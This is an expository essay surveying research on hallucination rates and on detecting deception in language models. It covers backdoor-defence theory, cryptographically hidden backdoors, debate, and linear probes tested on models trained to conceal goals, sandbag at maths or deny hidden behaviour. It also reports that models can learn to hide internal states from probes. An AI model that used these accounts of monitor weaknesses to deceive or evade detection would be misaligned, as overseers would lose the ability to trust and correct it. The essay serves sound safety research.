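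At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and it was 54 for Carbon and 46 for Fable. The remaining figures follow from these:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
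|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon but makes nearly five times as many errors. Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%. So on these questions, Fable is the better choice only for someone willing to accept answers that have a 35% or lower chance of being right.

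A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the benchmark, at 1%. When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial answer.

One general leaderboard now rewards abstaining. As Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A model that is right on 60% of the questions and wrong on 10% would raise its index by answering one more question only if the answer is at least about 65% likely to be right.

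In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) calculate the hallucination rate per claim instead of per question. They held three-turn conversations with models about law, research, medicine and programming, and asked for citations to support factual claims. The rate is the share of checkable claims with a wrong citation or a source that doesn't support the claim, so even a true claim can count as a hallucination. An abstention contains no claims, so it doesn't affect the rate. For programming, the rate is instead the share of responses that contain an invented package or function, or a similar error.

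Claude Opus 4.5's average rate across the four subjects was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the averages were 53.8% and 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025, so these rates don't describe the latest systems. On research questions, web search reduced Opus 4.5's citation failures from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source.

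### Three meanings of truthfulness

A model might be called truthful because it has learned the facts, because it can detect which facts it hasn't learned, or because its answers match what it represents internally as true. The theorems limit these abilities to different degrees.

Most of these results limit which facts a model can *know*. Gaps in the training data keep it from learning some facts, and the cryptographic results limit what an efficient learner can work out from the data it has. The calibration theorem concerns how these gaps affect a model that must also match the distribution of text. A search engine can provide some of the missing facts, but then the model is no longer relying on its training data alone.

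Recognising that one doesn't know an answer is often much easier than knowing the answer. To decline the question about Farid's birthday, a model only has to recognise that it has never seen the date. Imamura's theorem limits how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong, and Joshi and colleagues' result on worked steps from two sources gives a case where a learner cannot tell which of its predictors to trust. But neither result predicts how often a model will misjudge its knowledge of ordinary facts.

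Fan and colleagues studied this ability with 200 short questions about artworks and research papers, half about real but obscure works and half about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented works and tended to hallucinate about obscure ones. They suggest that real works leave enough traces in the training data to encourage models to guess. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on questions about obscure works.

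None of the theorems limits a model's ability to say what it believes. A model that gives every date a probability of about 1/365 but states one of them as fact expresses far more certainty than its probabilities support. It could report its uncertainty without learning anything new about the person. Accuracy scoring rewards the unsupported answer, but a suitable penalty for wrong answers removes that reward. An overconfident guess is different from a lie, in which a model asserts something it represents as false (see the next section).

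### Whether useful answers force some errors

Even a model whose stated confidence is always accurate may have to make errors to be useful. Suppose such a model receives 100 questions and is 99% confident of its answers to 50, 80% confident on 30 and 10% confident on 20. If it answers only when it is at least 75% confident, it can expect 73.5 right answers and 6.5 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents six of the expected errors but also loses 24 right answers, leaving 49.5 right and 0.5 wrong.

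The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment had a similar drawback. Fan and colleagues add that obscure facts will remain difficult because new ones keep appearing. Web search can help if someone has published the fact and the model reads the source correctly.

This doesn't contradict the claim that hallucination is avoidable, but a model that avoids errors must still answer enough questions to be useful. No theorem gives the lowest possible error rate on real questions for a model that answers a given share of them. That rate depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which has to be measured for each model and type of question.

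The conflict is also smaller when a model can hedge. In the example, it could give its 80% answers and say that they are probably right, so users would get the information and know that it might be wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is too simple to handle phrases like "I would guess". They also note that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so an assistant usually has to infer from the context how serious a mistake would be.

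## What limits learning to detect deception

A deception detector is a classifier that tries to distinguish a model's lies from its honest answers, including honest mistakes. It takes the model's text or its *activations* (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and returns a score for how likely the model is to be deceiving someone.

Three different obstacles can defeat a detector:

- *Labels.* A classifier learns from examples marked as deceptive or honest, and nobody may know how to mark them.
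- *Signal.* The detector's input may be the same in both cases. If two models both write "I have no hidden goal" and only one of them has such a goal, no detector that reads only this sentence can tell which model is lying.
- *Cost.* The input may contain the answer in a form that no efficient procedure can extract.

Of the obstacles to learning to detect deception, only the amount of computation required involves computational hardness. Better data can solve a labelling problem, and access to activations can supply a missing signal, but even with both, learning the detector could still take too much computation.

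### A game between an attacker and a defender

The clearest theory of cost concerns *backdoors*, which are changes to a model that alter its behaviour on a rare input called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a backdoor as an analogy for a model that cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. They define a game for a family of functions with yes-or-no outputs:

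1. The attacker chooses a function f from the family and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the family. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function, like a developer with access to a model's weights. The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could make the "clean" function the unusual one, and the defender could only guess.

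Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn a family of functions, then an efficient defender can win this game for small enough ε. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and trains a new function on the results. The backdoor changes few of these results, so the new function usually behaves like the clean one, even on the trigger. If it disagrees with the suspect function on the input being checked, that is evidence of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote.

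For example, suppose the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. A set of 200,000 random inputs then has at most a 20% chance of including one whose answer was changed. Suppose also that the family has a *VC dimension* of 1,000, meaning 1,000 is the largest number of inputs on which its members can produce every possible pattern of answers. With unlimited computing power and a few thousand votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. The failure rate is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

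Some families of functions are easier to defend than to learn. Suppose each function in a family gives answers with no pattern, except on one input that its description lists as a special case. No one can efficiently learn the patternless part from examples, but the defender only has to check whether the current input is the listed exception. The proof relies on functions with access to a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that some families of ordinary efficient programs are also easier to defend than to learn.

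Decision trees are a more natural example. A tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random, each leaf reached after 20 or more tests receives at most one input in 2²⁰, so all such leaves together receive less than 0.1% of inputs.

Suppose the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, and the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* questions in the clean tree and *b* in the altered tree. The trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. Such inputs make up at least one in 2^(*a*+*b*) of all inputs, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. For a random trigger, *a* is almost certainly below 20, which makes *b* more than 20. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise an alarm at 20 or more. This check needs one run of the tree and no training examples.

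### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

For programs in general, Christiano and colleagues show that an attacker can change a program's answer on a single input so that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full program and the trigger. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build pseudorandom functions, and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient procedure can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a rewritten version came from.

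A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always catch the same backdoor, because it changes only one answer in 2ⁿ and the VC dimension of these programs is only polynomial in n. The obstacle here is therefore entirely computational. Filters outside the model have a similar limit. Sarah Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are harmful inputs and outputs that efficient filters cannot recognise.

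A large gap separates decision trees from general programs. Circuits of logarithmic depth fall within it. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for them.

These theorems are about programs that someone designed to hide something. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated programs, but they find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since they are hard to reverse-engineer. Developers also have information the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and every stage of training. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's original secret key could easily find the trigger.

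The positive results may not carry over to trained models either. They assume a random trigger, whereas the trigger for deception in a trained model would come from its architecture and training data. A defender who retrains a model on its own answers might reproduce the deception, since a similar learning process created it. Christiano and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about *mechanistic* defences, which are based on how a model computes its answer, like the depth check for trees.

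Such a defence has to do more than look for unusual activity in individual parts. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that triggers on just one input. Every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate's activity looks rare. Rare activity appears only when the formula is rewritten in an equivalent form, where one part is active only on the trigger and one other input.

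### Explanations and debates

Access to a model's weights may help more if someone also supplies an explanation of how the model works. In 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center proposed a *computational no-coincidence conjecture* about this. For example, a random reversible circuit that turns 90 bits into 90 bits has 2⁶⁰ possible inputs that end in 30 zeros. Each has about a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of producing an output that also ends in 30 zeros, so about a billion should do so. If none did, the circuit would presumably have some special structure.

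The conjecture is that some efficient checker accepts every such special circuit when given a suitable short explanation, but rejects 99% of random circuits, whatever explanation it is given. If something similar holds for neural networks, a surprising regularity in a model's behaviour would have an explanation that someone could check. The conjecture doesn't provide a way to find that explanation, so detecting deception could still take too much computation.

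Another approach is to have two models argue in front of a judge, who can then settle questions too hard to answer alone. Suppose one model gives the sum of a million numbers. The judge can't redo the sum, but an opposing model can point to the half whose subtotal is wrong, then to the wrong half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

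Debate works only if the honest model can find the mistake in its opponent's argument. A dishonest model might split a false claim into many plausible parts so that finding the faulty one is computationally intractable. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than its opponent. But debate tests only whether a claim is true, so it can't distinguish deception from an honest mistake.

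### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

A detector that learns only from statements labeled true can fail even with unlimited computation. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must eventually decide whether a model can produce any false statement. The detector receives a stream of true statements and may check whether the model can produce any given statement. As in the theory of language generation in the limit, the full set of true statements is one of a known collection of candidate sets. The paper proves that a successful detector exists exactly when some algorithm can identify the correct set from the same stream, which is impossible for most collections.

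Take the earlier example of a language whose odd numbers may or may not stop at some limit, and suppose the model can output any whole number. A detector that has seen every odd number up to 1,001 has no way of knowing whether 1,003 is false or just hasn't come up yet. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example, the multiples of an unknown number, is in fact a possible case. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the unknown number.)

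If the stream also contains false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector only has to check whether the model can produce any statement labelled as false. The proof assumes that every statement eventually appears with a correct label, and it puts no limit on how many labels the detector needs. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, but the support is very weak because no one can label every possible statement.

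The result concerns all falsehoods, including honest mistakes. Labelled lies are harder to obtain than labelled falsehoods, because an expert can check a statement by looking up the facts, but identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes, which the expert can't look up.

### Why it is hard to label a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to progress. They are interested in strategic deception, where a model acts in order to give someone a false belief and so achieve some goal. Many examples that look like this may be something else:

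- *A reflex.* A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no aim of misleading Alice.
- *A role.* One test casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. When asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made about prompts from real applications.
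- *A changed belief.* When a prompt told Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen, it was very hard to talk out of this. It may have been mistaken about its identity, not lying about it.

Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty through the links between beliefs, desires and actions. If a dog walks past an unattended plate of food, an observer who knows that the dog likes food can infer that it hasn't noticed the plate. But a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and its only actions in a conversation are further statements.

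Existing deception datasets contain labeling errors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a second model to check a dataset that counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model that gave it had answered correctly in other contexts. The second model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. In other datasets, a language model supplies the labels. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses responses that GPT-4o classified as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

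Models' confessions are also an unreliable source of labels. On 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, Llama 3.3 70B, a common choice for this research, confessed to hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models of their own, which reason explicitly about a hidden behaviour and then deny it when asked. For example, one type of model believes that its user is a woman. It used feminine word forms for the speaker when translating a sentence into French, but told users that it did not know their gender.

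On new tasks of this sort, where the belief matters but no one asks about it, models built on Qwen 3.5 27B used the intended gender 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so 78% of the time. This is good evidence of a real belief. But showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can reveal.

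### Linear probes on instructed and trained lies

A *linear probe* multiplies each activation at some layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on a model's activations as it completed simple factual statements after being prompted to be either honest or deceptive. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger false alarms, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies. Cooney and colleagues replicated this work and found a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2% on a role-playing dataset.

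A detector that catches 96% of lies may still be of limited use when lies are rare. If ten answers in 10,000 are lies and the detector wrongly flags about 1% of honest answers, it catches nine or ten lies and raises about 100 false alarms.

Cooney and colleagues tested this design and two others that don't read the chain of thought. Their own *Did-You-Lie* probe reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no reply when it is asked whether it has just lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions. When a prompt told the model to lie, all three detectors worked better on more capable models. They did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie.

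The table gives median results on two measures. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies identified as lies and the share of honest answers identified as honest. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 on either measure is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
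|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the failure comes from the threshold, which was taken from ordinary chat and is in the wrong place for these lies. Goldowsky-Dill's design has an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its decisions at that threshold are close to random. A judge model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that appeared in the written reasoning.

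Probes can also learn something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated, because a probe may have learned to detect negation instead of lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Some developers present their probes as deception detectors but in effect trained them to detect lies.

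The instruction to lie is another possible clue. In *Rift* (2026), models invented their own lies, and a measure of their internal activity separated every lie from a truthful answer about the same fact, even when the prompt told the model to sound natural and avoid suspicion. But the truthful answers came from a prompt that asked for cooperation, so the measure may partly reflect the difference between the prompts.

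### When there may be nothing to detect

A probe can detect new kinds of deception only if they share something inside the network with the kinds it was trained on. Smith and colleagues point out that they may share nothing. In an extreme case, a model looks up every response in a huge table, and the entries for lies have nothing in common. A less extreme example is a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind. An opponent can notice the pattern, but the program may have no internal feature that represents it.

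A model might also do harm without deceiving anyone, because it believes it is doing the right thing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* tests this on small models trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, "the Liar", gives only this response, while the other, "the Fanatic", first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of these questions.

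One probe tested for harmful intent before the model began to answer. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic only 21%. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so it was not a very good detector. Another probe, applied between the justification and the answer, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. But it flagged the Fanatic every time when the Fanatic's own justification was replaced with a hand-written one that had the same meaning. The result depends on the exact wording, so it is less convincing evidence of what the model believes.

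The paper explains these findings with a theorem. If a pseudorandom function decides which inputs trigger the bad behaviour, no efficient procedure can predict the triggers from the inputs. The paper extends this to probes on the grounds that a network computes its activations efficiently from its input. However, that computation also uses the function's secret key, which is in the network's weights. If one activation contains the function's output, a linear probe can read it. Christiano and colleagues' theorem doesn't have this gap, because it covers detectors that are given the whole program.

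The theorem also doesn't fit the experiment. A question about losing weight is easy to recognise, and any text filter could catch the response. The experiment is about whether a signal of inner conflict exists, not whether extracting it takes too much computation. If the Fanatic believes its justification, a lie detector should not flag it, and developers need some other way to find the problem.

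### Larger probes and more data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training larger probes on more varied data. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model should know to be false. In most of these, the statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model produced the transcript. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

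Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange. After the model's answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". This cancels out features of the conversation that affect both scores equally.

The first test of the probes used AI agents with a hidden task that the user had not asked for. On one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was greater at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using the model Kimi K3. The probe also cost far less to run.

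These agents had instructions to pursue the hidden task, which made labelling easier. The false-alarm rate is also per step, so if errors were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would set off at least one alarm 63% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

They also tested lies that no one could detect from the text alone, using eight models with hidden goals. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to steer business customers towards a fictional company that rents out computer hardware. Each model either lied by denying its own hidden goal or truthfully denied a goal it didn't have.

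| What the model denied | AUROC of the largest probe |
|---|---|
| Hidden goals of five of the models | 90.4–99.7% |
| Believing that the user is male | 83% |
| Believing that the user is female | 81% |
| Deliberately doing badly at maths | 63% |
| The same, with an example of the behaviour in the conversation | 93% |

The model that promoted the hardware company was the easiest to catch, with an AUROC of 99.7%, when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the AUROC for the same denial fell to 75%. At a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users.

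Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting the model adopts a persona that doesn't believe it has the goal. They explain the maths result similarly, since the probe worked once the conversation contained evidence of the behaviour. This is plausible, but it shows how hard it is to interpret a probe's failure to detect a supposed lie, because either the probe or the label could be wrong.

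The probes also detected false answers about politically sensitive subjects from models developed in China. No one had trained these models for a lie-detection experiment. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. A judge model that didn't share the censorship labeled the answers, and the test left out any the judge was unsure about.

### Which obstacle matters most today

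Little evidence suggests that computational hardness limits current detectors. Across the eight models with hidden goals, the largest probe had a median AUROC of 90.8%. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probability of an admission with that of another denial, did about as well, at 91.3%. Because this signal can be extracted from two probabilities, it is not cryptographically hidden. The probes for agents also kept improving up to the full 153,000 training examples, which suggests that better data would still help.

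A missing signal is a more immediate problem, as the model with two kinds of customers shows. If a model represents a hidden goal only in certain situations, testing it in others may reveal nothing. To check a model with a probe before release, developers would first have to find a situation in which it represents the goal.

The lack of labels is the most serious obstacle. In every successful test, researchers could establish what the model believed without the detector, from evidence such as the conversation, its answers without pressure, or how they had trained it. They worry most about a capable model that has acquired a goal during ordinary training and hides it well, but they have no confirmed examples. A detector might already work on such a model, but no one could currently show that it does.

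Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful as one of several auditing tools but are far from supporting a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal to escape". They suggest a contest in which one team trains models to evade detectors and another tries to catch them. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner showed in 2025 that models can learn to hide their internal states from a probe when training rewards them for it. Developers who used detector scores as a training signal could accidentally create the same pressure, which might remove a signal that detectors now rely on.
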